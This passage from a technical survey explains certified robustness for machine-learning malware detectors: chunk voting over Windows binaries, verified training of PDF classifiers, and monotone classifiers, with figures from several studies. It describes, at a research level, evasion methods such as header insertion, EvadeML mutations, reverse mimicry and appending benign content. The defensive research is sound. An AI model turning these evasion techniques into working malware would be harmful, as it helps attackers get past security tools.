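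A better proof could not raise these limits much, because an attacker can win the vote in practice by adding chunks copied from a program that the base classifier already labels benign. The vote also fails without any deliberate evasion when malware is embedded in a much larger legitimate program. Most of the chunks are then harmless, so the majority vote is benign from the start and there is no correct verdict to certify.

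Still, half the file is a far higher limit than random deletion allows. Suppose the base classifier takes 512 bytes at a time from a one-megabyte program. If those bytes are what random deletion leaves, no certificate can exceed about 1,350 bytes. If they form a chunk, a certificate can cover an overwritten block of nearly 500,000 bytes. The difference comes from the threat model, because a single block leaves most chunks untouched, whereas the same number of bytes spread over the file could reach every chunk.

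### Bytes inserted in the middle

The count of Δ assumes that everything outside the block stays in place. Inserting bytes in the middle of a file shifts all the later content, so every later chunk begins and ends at a different point in the program and may change its vote.

The threat model of Saha and colleagues includes added bytes, but the DRSM bound covers them only at the end of the file. Appended bytes replace some of the zeros that pad a short file, so they count as an overwritten block, with the 2Δ margin. Anything past two megabytes never reaches the classifier. Bytes added earlier in the file shift the contents of all later windows. Saha and colleagues list one such attack as fully within their threat model. It extends the header at the front of the program to make room for new bytes. The extension is contiguous, but the bound does not cover this attack because it shifts everything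 after the header.

In *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023) also certified robustness only against overwriting and appending. The 2024 system adds an alignment step, padding the headers and each section with zeros to a whole number of chunks before splitting the file. During both training and testing, the detector pads its own copy of the file, leaving the program on disk unchanged.

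For example, a program split into 4,096-byte chunks might have 1,024 bytes of headers, 10,240 bytes of code and 6,144 bytes of data. Without padding, it makes five chunks, and the first contains the headers and the start of the code. If an attacker inserts 1,024 bytes between the headers and the code, all five chunks change. With padding, the headers take up one chunk, the code three and the data two. The inserted bytes fit into the padding after the headers, so one chunk changes and the other five stay the same.

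A longer insertion would add whole chunks and move the code and data further back. The chunks holding that code and data would still cast the same votes, because a single base classifier labels every chunk without knowing its position. The same padding would not be enough for DRSM, because a window that moved back by one place would go to a different copy of MalConv, which might label it differently.

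The alignment step covers bytes added at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file. It does not cover bytes inserted inside a section, which still shift the rest of that section. Inserting bytes inside a code section is harder for the attacker, who has to correct the jumps and addresses this disturbs. Alignment also requires the detector's file parser to find the same section boundaries before and after the attack.

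The insertion proof also does not cover changes to the headers. An attacker who adds a section has to enter it in the section table, and one who moves existing sections has to correct their recorded positions. These overwrites are small, but each header chunk they change can flip its vote and reduce the lead by two votes. If the headers fill two chunks, the verifier should allow for a loss of up to four votes. This allowance matters much more in a file with ten chunks than in one with 1,000.

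### Several blocks, and single bytes

If an attacker overwrites several separate blocks, the numbers of chunks they touch add up:

Δ = (⌈p₁/z⌉ + 1) + (⌈p₂/z⌉ + 1) + …

Each block can overlap one extra chunk, so splitting the edits helps the attacker. In the example with 900 malicious votes against 100, the guarantee covers up to 204,288 overwritten bytes in one block, but only 199,680 in total across ten equal blocks and 153,600 across a hundred.

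The formula counts two chunks for each edit, but an edit that overwrites a single byte affects only one. An attacker who overwrites 400 bytes in 400 different chunks can therefore at most tie the vote on the example file, which leaves the verdict unchanged. Those 400 bytes are more than the 137 that Huang and colleagues certify for a typical program when they delete 99.5 percent of the bytes. With 512-byte chunks and a unanimous vote, chunk voting certifies more overwritten bytes, wherever those bytes are, than their method for any file longer than about 140 kilobytes.

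Random deletion gives a stronger guarantee than chunk voting when an attacker inserts or deletes single bytes. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start of a 400-kilobyte code section, nearly 800 chunks shift and may change their votes, so the chunk certificate guarantees nothing. Random deletion's certificate uses edit distance, which counts the same insertion as one edit.

### Certified accuracy of DRSM

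Saha and colleagues tested DRSM on part of PACE, a collection they assembled in August 2022. It has about 15,500 benign programs, mostly from download sites such as SourceForge and CNET, and as many malicious ones from VirusShare. The table gives certified accuracy for one overwritten block.

| Block size | DRSM-8 | DRSM-16 | DRSM-24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 KB | 40.9% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| 240 KB | 40.9% | 31.8% | 45.1% |
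| 480 KB | 18.9% | 17.0% | 21.3% |
| 720 KB | 3.7% | 8.3% | 8.5% |

The best result is 53.97 percent, for DRSM-24 and blocks of up to 80 kilobytes. Using more windows usually helps because a small block can then change a smaller share of the votes, but it lowers clean accuracy. DRSM-8's result is the same for 80 and 240 kilobytes because a block of either size can touch at most two of its windows. DRSM-4 has only four windows, so when a block can touch two of them, a file can be certified only if all four vote malicious. Benign files can therefore never be certified, and DRSM-4's result is 12.2 percent.

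Proofs rarely cover blocks this large. But a certified accuracy of 54 percent is low for a detector with a clean accuracy of about 90 percent, and the zero padding is a likely reason. A program of up to about 350 kilobytes fills at most four of the 24 windows. The other 20 or more contain only zeros, so their votes are the same whether the program is malware or harmless.

If four windows have content and the 20 empty ones split evenly, four malicious votes make the result 14 to 10, a lead of four that is just enough for a certificate at Δ = 2. Four benign votes give the same lead, but a benign file needs a larger one. Benign files are even further from a certificate if the empty windows lean towards malicious, and malicious files lose theirs if the empty windows lean towards benign. For programs this short, DRSM-24 can therefore certify malware or harmless software of a given length, but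 never both. About half the test files are malware, so a test set made up mostly of short programs would keep certified accuracy near 50 percent however good the base classifiers were. How much of the gap this explains depends on how many of the files are that short.

The padding can also produce certificates that mean little. If most of the empty windows vote malicious, DRSM may certify a 100-kilobyte malware file against an 80-kilobyte block, which could replace most of the program. The proof would be correct, but the verdict would depend mainly on the file's length.

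### Certified accuracy with small chunks

Gibert and colleagues used BODMAS, a dataset of Windows programs from August 2019 to September 2020, and kept only files of up to one megabyte. This left 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious programs. The newest formed the test set. They measured the size of each attack block as a percentage of the file's size. With MalConv as the base classifier, certified accuracy was as follows.

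| Block, as share of the file | Overwriting, z = 512 | Overwriting, z = 4,096 | Insertion, z = 512 | Insertion, z = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95.4% | 92.0% | 95.8% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 89.8% | 94.9% | 93.5% |
| 20% | 88.2% | 83.5% | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| 30% | 80.5% | 71.6% | 91.6% | 89.5% |
| 40% | 62.5% | 49.1% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 85.6% | 83.6% |
| 80% | 0% | 0% | 65.1% | 58.1% |
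| 90% | 0% | 0% | 43.1% | 32.0% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Certifying a file against an insertion requires half the vote margin per chunk that an overwrite does, so certified accuracy for an insertion of 40 percent is almost the same as for an overwrite of 20 percent. It falls to zero, as it must, when the overwrite covers half the file or the insertion is as large as the whole file. The steep fall just before those points shows that many files have large majorities but few have nearly unanimous votes. Two other neural networks, MalConvGCT and AvastConv, gave similar curves, so the result does not depend much on the base classifier. The insertion figures use the margin of Δ and leave out header edits, so a stricter count would lower them slightly, mostly for small files.

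Small chunks do better in the table because they give more votes, so the extra chunk that a block may overlap matters less. A program of 10,000 bytes makes only three chunks of 4,096 bytes. A two-byte block across a boundary could flip two of the three votes, so no program of that size can be certified against overwriting. With chunks of 512 bytes, the same program has 20 votes. But smaller chunks also give the base classifier less data, and they do not always do better. With MalConv, chunks of 1,024 bytes did worse than chunks of 2,048 against small blocks because the base classifier for the 1,024-byte chunks was less accurate.

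### Why 54 percent and 95 percent are not rival scores

The best DRSM figure looks much worse than the top row for the smaller chunks, but block size is measured differently in the two results. An 80-kilobyte block is 4 percent of DRSM's two-megabyte input, but 80 percent of a 100-kilobyte program. A 1 percent block of that program is one kilobyte. The Gibert group's method could never certify a 100-kilobyte program against an 80-kilobyte overwrite, and many of the files that count as certified at 1 percent would not be certified in a test with blocks of a fixed size.

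The programs also come from different collections and years, and only one of the two groups excluded large files. The comparison still suggests that letting the number of votes grow with the file works better than padding every file to the same length, because empty windows never vote. But the published figures cannot show how much of the difference comes from this.

In *EXE-Bench*, the closest thing to a common test, Ponte, Gibert and colleagues (2026) retrained both designs and other detectors on the same set of about 600,000 programs. They compared the designs by several measures, including how well they detect attacked files, but did not compute certified accuracy. The benchmark gives 32,768 bytes as an example of a fixed chunk size. At that size, a program shorter than about 98 kilobytes has at most three votes and cannot be certified against overwriting.

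*EXE-Bench* also includes two variants from *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De) Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024). Each chunk is a fixed share of the file, such as 10 percent, and the detector takes the chunks either in order or from random places. Using a fixed share guarantees a reasonable number of votes even for a small file. But when an attacker appends bytes, the file gets longer and so does every chunk. All the votes may then change, so the insertion bound no longer applies, even to bytes added at the end.

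## How can a PDF classifier be trained to withstand added and removed parts of the document?

Random deletion and chunk voting both guarantee robustness only when the attacker changes a limited number of bytes. This limit fits PDFs poorly, because a single edit often adds whole pages. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a malicious PDF got past Gmail's scanner with 12,188 added objects in its page tree. They therefore limit how many main branches the attacker may edit, but allow edits of any size within them. They train neural networks to withstand these edits, and for most malicious test files a verifier can prove that no such edit changes the verdict.

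### From a document to a list of zeros and ones

The features come from the detector Hidost, which goes back to Šrndić and Laskov's *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure* (2013). In a ten-week trial with weekly retraining, their method beat the best antivirus engine on VirusTotal in seven weeks, tied in one and lost in two. Hidost's features record which addresses a PDF's tree contains. For a small malicious PDF, the tree might look like this:

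```
/Root
├── /Type
├── /Pages
│   ├── /Count
│   └── /Kids
└── /OpenAction
    ├── /S
    └── /JS
        ├── /Filter
        └── /Length
```

The /S entry marks the action as JavaScript, and the /JS entry leads to the exploit. Suppose a detector tracks ten addresses, including three that are not in this PDF.

| Subtree | Tracked addresses | Values |
|---|---|---|
| /Type | /Root/Type | 1 |
| /Pages | /Root/Pages/Count, /Root/Pages/Kids, /Root/Pages/Kids/Annots | 1, 1, 0 |
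| /OpenAction | /Root/OpenAction/S, /Root/OpenAction/JS, /Root/OpenAction/JS/Filter, /Root/OpenAction/JS/Length | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| /Metadata | /Root/Metadata/Type, /Root/Metadata/Length | 0, 0 |

The feature vector is then 1 110 1111 00. The networks of Chen and colleagues use all 3,514 distinct paths in their training files as addresses. These paths fall into 42 subtrees.

The features record where objects are but not what they contain. An attacker can completely rewrite the exploit's JavaScript without changing any feature, so no proof is needed to guarantee that the verdict stays the same. However, a harmless PDF with the same structure as a malicious one also gets the same verdict.

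### Which edits the properties allow

The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of subtrees directly under the root that differ, however large the differences are. (The published formula collects the subtrees that appear in only one of the two files. Read literally, it would count an altered subtree twice, but Chen and colleagues count it once.)

Chen and colleagues define robustness properties for malicious files only. The insertion property at distance 1 holds for a file if the classifier still labels it malicious whatever the attacker adds in any one subtree. The deletion property at distance 1 holds if the label survives any removal from one subtree. They also tested deletion in two subtrees, insertion in 41 of the 42 subtrees, and insertion in all 42.

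In the example, an insertion can only turn zeros into ones. /Pages has one zero and /Metadata has two, so at distance 1 the attacker can reach four new vectors, such as 1 111 1111 00 and 1 110 1111 11. Reaching 1 111 1111 11 takes insertions in two subtrees. Deletion turns ones into zeros. At distance 1 it gives one new vector through /Type, three through /Pages and 15 through /OpenAction. Chen, Wang and colleagues note in *Certified Robustness Properties for Security Classifiers* that at distance 2 the attacker has three pairs of subtrees to choose from. The attacker can then reach 82 new vectors. In the real detector, the features under /Pages alone have 2¹¹⁹⁵ possible combinations.

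Many of these vectors belong to files that no longer work. Deleting /Root/OpenAction/JS removes the exploit, and a script inserted without its /S entry does not run. Some vectors match no PDF, such as one in which /JS is absent but /JS/Filter is present. Chen and colleagues accept these vectors because checking every variant in a sandbox during training would take too long. The drawback is a stricter property, because a malicious PDF without its exploit may have exactly the same features as a simple harmless one, and a network with the deletion property has to flag both.

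The sets may also be too small, because they assume that an insertion in one subtree leaves the features of the others unchanged. Hidost keeps only the shortest path to each object, so if an attacker adds a shorter path to the exploit from another subtree, the old path might disappear from the features. The edit would then remove features as well as add them, and the insertion property would not cover it.

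### Bounding a small network

A network with three input features is enough to show how the verifier works. Let a stand for /Root/OpenAction/JS, b for /Root/Metadata/Type and c for /Root/Metadata/Length. The network computes two intermediate values and a margin:

u = max(0, b + c − 1)

v = max(0, b − c)

margin = 0.5 + 1.3a − u − v

The function max(0, z), called a ReLU, is a standard component of neural networks. A positive margin means a malicious verdict. The malicious file has a = 1 and b = c = 0, so its margin is 1.8.

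Suppose the attacker may insert anything under /Metadata. The verifier lets b and c take any value from 0 to 1, because a continuous range is easier to analyse than separate combinations of 0s and 1s. It must then find a lower bound on the margin.

The simplest method bounds each value separately. Both b + c − 1 and b − c lie between −1 and 1, so u and v are each at most 1. The margin is therefore at least 1.8 − 1 − 1 = −0.2, which is too low for a certificate. The bound is this low because the method ignores that u and v cannot both be 1, since u = 1 requires c = 1 and v = 1 requires c = 0.

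Chen and colleagues use symbolic interval analysis, which tracks this connection by expressing u and v in terms of b and c. The ReLU has a kink at zero, which complicates the algebra, so the verifier encloses its graph between two straight lines. This is called a convex over-approximation because the region between the lines is convex, meaning that it has no dents, and contains every value the ReLU can take, along with some it cannot.

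Only the upper line matters in the example. For inputs from −1 to 1 it is (z + 1)/2, which gives

u ≤ (b + c)/2

v ≤ (b − c + 1)/2

Adding the two cancels c, so u + v ≤ b + 0.5 ≤ 1.5. The margin is at least 0.3, which certifies the file. The true minimum is 0.8, so the bound is still somewhat loose.

The real networks have two hidden layers of 200 ReLUs each, and the verifier carries the expressions through both. The bounds get looser at any ReLU whose input could be either positive or negative. The verifier repeats the calculation for every choice of subtree, and every calculation has to succeed. Insertion at distance 1 requires 42 calculations per file. Deletion requires fewer than five on average, because malicious PDFs usually have only a few subtrees to delete from.

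### Training against the bound

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its loss, which is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label. For a malicious file, the usual loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is the margin, so a margin of 1.8 gives a loss of 0.15.

Verified training adds a loss for the worst case. For each malicious training file, it works as follows.

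1. Take the set of feature vectors that the property allows.
2. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole set.
3. Insert the bound into the loss formula. In the example, 0.3 gives a loss of 0.55.
4. Add the ordinary loss with equal weight, for a total of 0.71.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the total.

Training could, for example, reduce the weight on v from 1 to 0.6. This would raise the guaranteed margin from 0.3 to 0.5 and lower the total loss to 0.63. But a harmless PDF with a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0 would move from a margin of −0.5 to −0.1, closer to a false alarm. The ordinary loss on harmless files pushes the weight back up, so training has to balance the two effects.

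Chen and colleagues train a network for several properties by alternating between small batches of training examples for ordinary accuracy, robustness to insertion and robustness to deletion. They compare the results with adversarial training, which uses the worst edit an attack finds instead of a bound over all edits. An attack can miss the worst edit, so a low loss in adversarial training doesn't prove that the network is robust.

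### What the verifier could certify

The table gives certified accuracy in percent on 3,416 malicious test files. The headings give the number of subtrees in which the attacker may delete or insert.

| Model | Delete in 1 | Delete in 2 | Insert in 1 | Insert in 41 | Insert in all 42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 90.25 | 49.82 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training, delete 1 and insert 1 | 98.51 | 87.47 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
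| Ensemble | 97.22 | 7.43 | 99.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Monotone classifier, 100 trees | 7.67 | 0 | 99.04 | 99.04 | 99.04 |
| Verified training, delete 1 | 99.77 | 89.43 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, insert 1 | 46.43 | 1.26 | 99.77 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, insert 42 | 62.68 | 6.12 | 91.86 | 99.21 | 99.21 |
| Verified training, delete 1 and insert 1 | 99.68 | 85.28 | 91.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Verified training, delete 1, insert 1 and insert 42 | 99.03 | 58.58 | 99.00 | 88.96 | 88.99 |

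Without any special training, the network withstands deletion on 90 percent of files, but its certified accuracy for insertion is zero. The zero reflects a real vulnerability and not just a weakness of the verifier, since an attack that inserted features in a single subtree evaded the network on every file. A likely explanation is that malicious PDFs in this dataset are sparse and the network detects them partly by the features they lack, so deletion makes them sparser while insertion makes them look like ordinary documents.

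Verified training on one-subtree insertions raises certified accuracy for insertion to 99.77 percent but roughly halves it for deletion. To withstand insertions, a network has to rely on features that the malicious file already has, which an attacker can delete. Training on both properties gives a certified accuracy of 99.68 percent for deletion and 91.86 percent for insertion. It also gives 85.28 percent for deletion in two subtrees, which was not part of the training.

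Adversarial training looks much better in tests than in proofs. An attack limited to one-subtree insertions failed on 84.6 percent of files, but the verifier could not certify any, so the true share of robust files could lie anywhere from 0 to 84.6 percent. The attack is clearly not the strongest possible, because it failed on even more files, 94.7 percent, when it could insert in all 42 subtrees, although it could have done better by repeating its one-subtree edits. For the network with verified training on both properties, the range for one-subtree insertions is much narrower, from 91.86 to 99.97 percent.

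The verifier also fails to certify some robust files. For the network trained on insertion in all 42 subtrees, the table lists 99.21 percent for insertion in all 42 but only 91.86 percent for insertion in one. Any file that withstands insertion in all 42 subtrees also withstands it in one, so the true figure for one subtree must be at least 99.21 percent.

The ensemble's certified accuracy of 99.97 percent was derived from its design rather than computed by the verifier. The ensemble makes copies of the PDF with one subtree removed from each, and labels the file malicious if the base network flags any copy. If an attacker adds one new subtree, the copy without it is identical to the original file, so the ensemble catches the edited file as long as the base network flags the original. With two new subtrees, every copy contains at least one of them, and certified accuracy falls to zero. An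 attacker can also add content to an existing subtree. The copy without that subtree then lacks some of the original content too, so the base network would have to flag the file without that content. Chen and colleagues use the ensemble's accuracy on unedited malware as its certified accuracy, which may be too high for this kind of insertion.

All of these figures exclude 32 malicious test files that the parser could not handle. The certificates start from the parser's tree, so no property of the network can rule out an attack that makes the parser fail. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* that a malformed PDF can do this while its exploit still runs in the victim's reader.

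### When the attacker edits several subtrees

Separate certificates for insertion and deletion do not guarantee robustness to both at once. In the three-feature network, deleting *a* leaves a margin of 0.5 and the worst insertion under /Metadata leaves 0.8, so the file is safe against either edit alone. If the attacker deletes *a* and sets *b* to 1, the margin falls to −0.5 and the network classifies the file as benign.

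Attackers have good reason to combine insertion and deletion. They can move an exploit from /Root/OpenAction/JS to another place that triggers it, such as /Root/Pages/Kids/AA, which deletes from one subtree and inserts into another. Chen and colleagues say that their properties cover such a move when a network has been trained on both the insertion and deletion properties. Strictly, the certificates cover the deletion and the insertion separately, not in combination.

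For insertions alone, the number of choices to check first rises and then falls with the number of subtrees. There are 42 choices with one subtree, 861 with two, and more than 500 billion with 21, but only 42 with 41 subtrees and one with all 42. Chen and colleagues tested only distances 1, 41 and 42. The robustness of the network trained on deletion and insertion at distance 1 falls from 91.86 percent at distance 1 to zero at distance 41. An attack also succeeded on every file at distance 41, so the network really is fragile there. It is unknown how quickly its robustness falls between those distances.

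Adding insertion in all 42 subtrees to the training raises that figure from zero to about 89 percent, but lowers certified accuracy for deletion in two subtrees from 85.28 to 58.58 percent.

No training method can extend the guarantee to unlimited insertions and deletions together. An attacker could then delete everything in a malicious PDF and insert the contents of any harmless one. The allowed set would contain every possible feature vector, so only a detector that flags every PDF would satisfy the property.

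### Attackers outside the properties

Chen and colleagues hoped that ruling out simple edits would also make evasion harder for attackers who ignore the limits. Their main test used an improved version of EvadeML, a program that evolves evasive PDFs by randomly inserting, deleting and replacing objects. It runs each variant in a sandbox to check that it is still malicious, then continues from the variants the detector scores as most benign. The inserted objects came from four harmless PDFs. The attack started from about 500 malicious files and eventually evaded each of the following models on all of them.

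| Model | Mutations needed to evade all files | Feature changes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 2 | 133 |
| Adversarial training | 6 | 252 |
| Ensemble | 7 | 300 |
| Verified training, delete 1 and insert 1 | 43 | 475 |

Verified training made evasion harder but did not prevent it. The number of feature changes is a poor measure of the attacker's effort, since inserting one large subtree can change hundreds of features. The number of mutations is more informative. The most difficult file needed 43, but the median was 11. When Chen and colleagues adapted the attack to spread its edits over different subtrees, the median fell to 8. A program makes these edits automatically, and evading each model took between three days and two weeks.

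The network trained on all three properties was harder to evade. Chen and colleagues attacked it by combining scattered edits with moves of the exploit, and after three weeks the attack still failed on 44 percent of files. The search had become stuck, and they say it would need improvement to evade the model fully, so 44 percent is not a lower limit on robustness. A monotone classifier did much worse against moves, and a single move evaded it on about 70 percent of files.

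Another attack had full access to each network and could change any feature. It evaded the ordinary network on all files with at most 19 changes, whereas evading the three-property network took up to 68. The network trained on deletion and insertion at distance 1 withstood the attack on 7.38 percent of files after 200,000 steps. But the attack had made no progress on that network since step 60, which suggests it was stuck.

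These results are also weak evidence about working malware. Chen and colleagues turned 495 of the altered vectors for each network back into PDFs and ran them. If an attack counts as successful only when the PDF is still malicious and evades detection, the attack failed on an average of 94 percent of files. By this measure, the ordinary network withstood the attack on 98.78 percent of files and the three-property network on only 87.88 percent. The attack usually destroyed the exploit, so the difference may reflect which features it deleted.

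Reverse mimicry inserts an exploit into a harmless PDF. Chen and colleagues made 250 working examples. The ordinary network and the network trained on deletion and insertion at distance 1 missed all of them, while the three-property network detected 50.8 percent and the monotone classifier 48.8 percent. None of the properties was designed for this attack, but the property for insertion in all 42 subtrees can still cover it. If the new file contains all the tracked features of the original malware, it could also have come from that malware through insertions alone, so the property applies. If any of those features are missing, the guarantee does not apply.

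Later tests of the three-property network gave similar results. Liu, Ming and colleagues, in *VAPD*, found that the adapted version of EvadeML again failed on 44 percent of files, and that the network caught 53 percent of reverse-mimicry files. Their detector, VAPD, learns to reconstruct the path features of harmless PDFs and flags any file it reconstructs badly. It withstood the same two attacks on 94 and 89 percent of files, respectively. The detector in *Analyzing PDFs like Binaries* uses a language model to process the objects and a graph of their references, and it caught every reverse-mimicry file. These results show that verified training is not the only way to resist the known attacks, but neither detector has a certificate, so a stronger attack could lower the figures.

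### Smoothing the features of a PDF

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) uses randomized smoothing to provide a guarantee for PDFs. Giri and colleagues (2026) describe it as combining smoothing with constraints on the features and ranking features by their Shapley values, which measure how much each one contributes to a verdict. It is designed to defend against attackers who edit real files as well as those who change features directly. CertRob is the only certified PDF detector in Giri and colleagues' comparison of malware defences, although the comparison omits the verified networks of Chen and colleagues.

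Smoothing could help with combined edits, where the subtree properties are weak. A smoothing certificate for binary features usually covers any combination of insertions and deletions up to a certain number, anywhere in the tree.

One edit to a PDF can change many features, which makes certification difficult. An insertion under /Pages, for example, can change 1,195 of the 3,514 path features. With the masking method that Levine and Feizi developed for images, certifying against any 1,195 changes would require each masked copy to keep only one feature, even if the vote were unanimous, because the chance that two features are both unaltered is below one half. This kind of certificate is therefore practical for a few changes spread over the tree, but not for a large insertion of pages.

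## Can a detector withstand additions of any size?

The byte certificates described so far all have a size limit, but an attacker can add extra content with almost no effort. In 2019 Microsoft described an attack in which researchers appended strings from a computer game to well-known malware until machine-learning models stopped classifying it as malicious.

A monotone classifier's score never falls when a feature value rises. If additions can only raise feature values, no amount of added content can turn a malicious verdict benign. This is why the monotone classifier in the PDF comparison had the same certified accuracy for insertions into one subtree as for insertions into all 42.

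### The proof and a small example

As before, φ(P) stands for the features of program P, f for the score and τ for the threshold. Write x ≤ x′ when no feature is lower in x′ than in x. Suppose the detector flags P, and additions turn P into P′. Then

φ(P) ≤ φ(P′), because additions never lower a feature, and

f(φ(P′)) ≥ f(φ(P)) ≥ τ, because f is monotone.

The proof does not depend on the size of the addition or on the particular file, so there is no need to compute a certificate for each program. Certified accuracy on malicious files therefore equals the share of malware that the detector catches.

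An ordinary classifier might score programs on three features, each 0 or 1. Feature a is 1 if the program imports a function for writing into another program's memory, b is 1 if its code is packed (compressed or encrypted until it runs), and c is 1 if it imports the Windows library for "Open" and "Save" dialogs. The score is 2a + b − 2c, with a threshold of 2 for flagging malware. Packed malware with a = b = 1 and c = 0 scores 3 and is flagged. If the attacker adds an unused import of the dialog library, the score drops to 1 and the malware passes.

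A monotone classifier can't give c a negative weight, so suppose it uses 2a + b. The packed malware now scores 3 with or without the extra import. Unpacked malware with only a = 1 scores 2, and additions can raise that score to 3 but never lower it. But a harmless debugger with a = c = 1 also scores 2. The ordinary classifier gave it 0 because the dialog library lowered its score. Raising the threshold to 3 would stop the classifier from flagging the debugger, but it would also miss the unpacked malware.

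Monotone classifiers can be more complex than simple sums. Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, points out that a network with non-negative weights on yes-or-no features learns a monotone Boolean function, which can combine features with "and" and "or" but not with "not". For example, it can flag a program that is packed and writes to another program's memory, but it cannot make an exception for programs that also have a dialog box.

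### Finding features that an attacker can only raise

The harder task is to find features that additions cannot lower. In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) examined about 200,000 features of Windows programs to determine in which direction an attacker could easily change each one. They kept about half. The features came from the file itself and from running it in a sandbox.

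Imported functions, file accesses and changes to the Windows registry were suitable because an attacker can easily add unneeded ones, but removing needed ones may break the malware. Incer and colleagues dropped the internet addresses that a program contacts, which an attacker can change at will, and short sequences of Windows function calls, which extra calls can break up.

Other features became usable after recoding:

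- An attacker can load the same function when the program starts or while it runs, so a single feature covers both.
- Switching from one packer to another would lower one feature and raise another. The detector therefore records only whether it finds any packer.
- A signature from a trusted company is easy to remove but hard to obtain. The feature is 1 when the signature is missing, so removing it raises the value.

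The classifier was XGBoost, which adds up the scores of many decision trees. When a tree splits on a feature, training bounds the scores so that the branch for lower values can never give a higher score than the branch for higher values. This makes each tree monotone, and therefore their sum as well.

This detector caught 61.9 percent of malware at a false positive rate of 1 percent, averaged over five test periods. That figure is also its certified accuracy on malware, provided that Incer and colleagues judged the features correctly. Some of their judgements are open to doubt. Malware that recognises the sandbox can hold back its file accesses there, which lowers those features without changing what it does on a victim's computer. Attackers also sometimes obtain trusted signatures. Microsoft names several malware families that did so, often by impersonating registered businesses.

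Incer and colleagues also tested a hybrid that flags a file if either the monotone classifier or an ordinary one does. It caught 73 percent of malware at a false positive rate of about 1 percent. The monotone classifier caught 56 percent, and additions cannot hide those files. An attacker may be able to hide the 17 percent that only the ordinary classifier caught.

Inspired by this work, Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus service in late 2018. Defender runs them beside its ordinary models and combines the results with a further layer of classifiers. Microsoft says one monotone model blocked malware missed by every other model, on an average of 200,000 devices a month. The "either one" rule keeps the guarantee because the ordinary classifier cannot overrule a malicious verdict from the monotone one. Defender's further layer keeps the guarantee only if it cannot overrule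 that verdict either, and Microsoft does not say whether this is the case.

### Non-negative weights in MalConv

In *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) applied the idea to detectors that read raw bytes. After each training step, they set every negative weight to zero. One of their models classifies files by whether they contain particular six-byte sequences. Without the constraint, adding the 41 most benign-looking sequences evaded it on every file. Under the constraint, no sequence counts as evidence that a file is benign, so adding sequences doesn't help an attacker.

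An attack on MalConv appended a section to 1,000 malicious files and optimised its contents. The ordinary network missed 95.4 percent of the altered files, and the non-negative one missed 0.6 percent. In theory the second figure should have been zero, but MalConv pads every file to the same length. Malware in the training data was shorter on average than harmless software, so the network had learned to treat padding as slightly malicious. An appended section replaces some of the padding and removes that evidence. Random bytes worked just as well as optimised ones.

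Fleshman and colleagues suggest representing padding by zeros inside the network. If all other bytes have non-negative representations, replacing padding cannot lower the score, so the proof holds for appended bytes. They also expect the defence to work when an attacker inserts bytes between functions, but the proof does not cover that case. MalConv examines consecutive windows of 500 bytes, so an insertion changes how the windows divide the later content, and a filter's strongest response may fall.

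Kargarnovin, Sadeghzadeh and Jalili (2021), in *Mal2GCN*, trace the problem to how MalConv represents bytes. MalConv maps each byte value to a learned list of numbers, and these lists have no common order. Replacing one byte with another can therefore lower the score even if every weight in the network is non-negative. The paper also cites three studies in which attacks evaded non-negative MalConv by appending bytes.

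At least one widely used version of the network had a different fault. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing*, the version supplied for a public evasion competition used a softmax output, which cancels the constraint. A two-output softmax network computes a malicious score s_M and a benign score s_B, and converts them into a probability of malware:

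e^(s_M) / (e^(s_M) + e^(s_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_M − s_B))).

The classification depends only on the difference between the two scores. In the three-feature example, let s_M = 2a + b and s_B = 2c. Every weight is non-negative, yet the difference is 2a + b − 2c, the same score that an attacker defeated by adding an unused import. Fleshman and colleagues knew of this problem from a 2015 proof by Chorowski and Zurada that a non-negative softmax network has an equivalent network without the constraint. They therefore used a single output that measures only maliciousness. An attack on a softmax version doesn't show whether the single-output design is vulnerable.

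Requiring non-negative weights in only the last layer is not enough either, because additions can lower the values that reach it. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) tried this on a standard network for Android malware in *More Is Never Less*, and an attacker with full knowledge of the network still evaded it on every file. The attack never succeeded when all layers had non-negative weights.

Herzog and colleagues' own detector, MalSets, needs non-negative weights only in its last layer. It converts each feature of an app, such as a permission or the name of a function, separately into a list of 200 numbers, then keeps the largest value in each of the 200 positions. An added feature can raise a maximum but never lower it, so the earlier layers can have weights of either sign. In tests, Herzog and colleagues added up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. None of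 the five attacks evaded MalSets in 30 months of test data. Without the non-negative last layer, the strongest attack evaded the same design about 96 percent of the time.

The same reasoning can apply to a program's behaviour. In *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018), the detector reads a log of what a program does, and adding lines to the log can raise its score but never lower it.

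### Every robust detector is monotone in some features

Gimenez and colleagues give a general theory that covers these designs. They order programs by writing P ⪯ P′ if the transformations available to the attacker can turn P into P′. Many pairs are unrelated in this order, and some are related in both directions, for instance if the attacker can rename a section and then change the name back.

A feature is monotone for this attacker if P ⪯ P′ implies that its value for P′ is at least as high as for P. If the attacker can turn each of two programs into the other, a monotone feature must have the same value for both, so it cannot depend on section names that the attacker can change freely. The main proposition is that a monotone classifier with monotone features makes a robust detector. Its proof is the two-line proof above, with "additions" replaced by any set of transformations.

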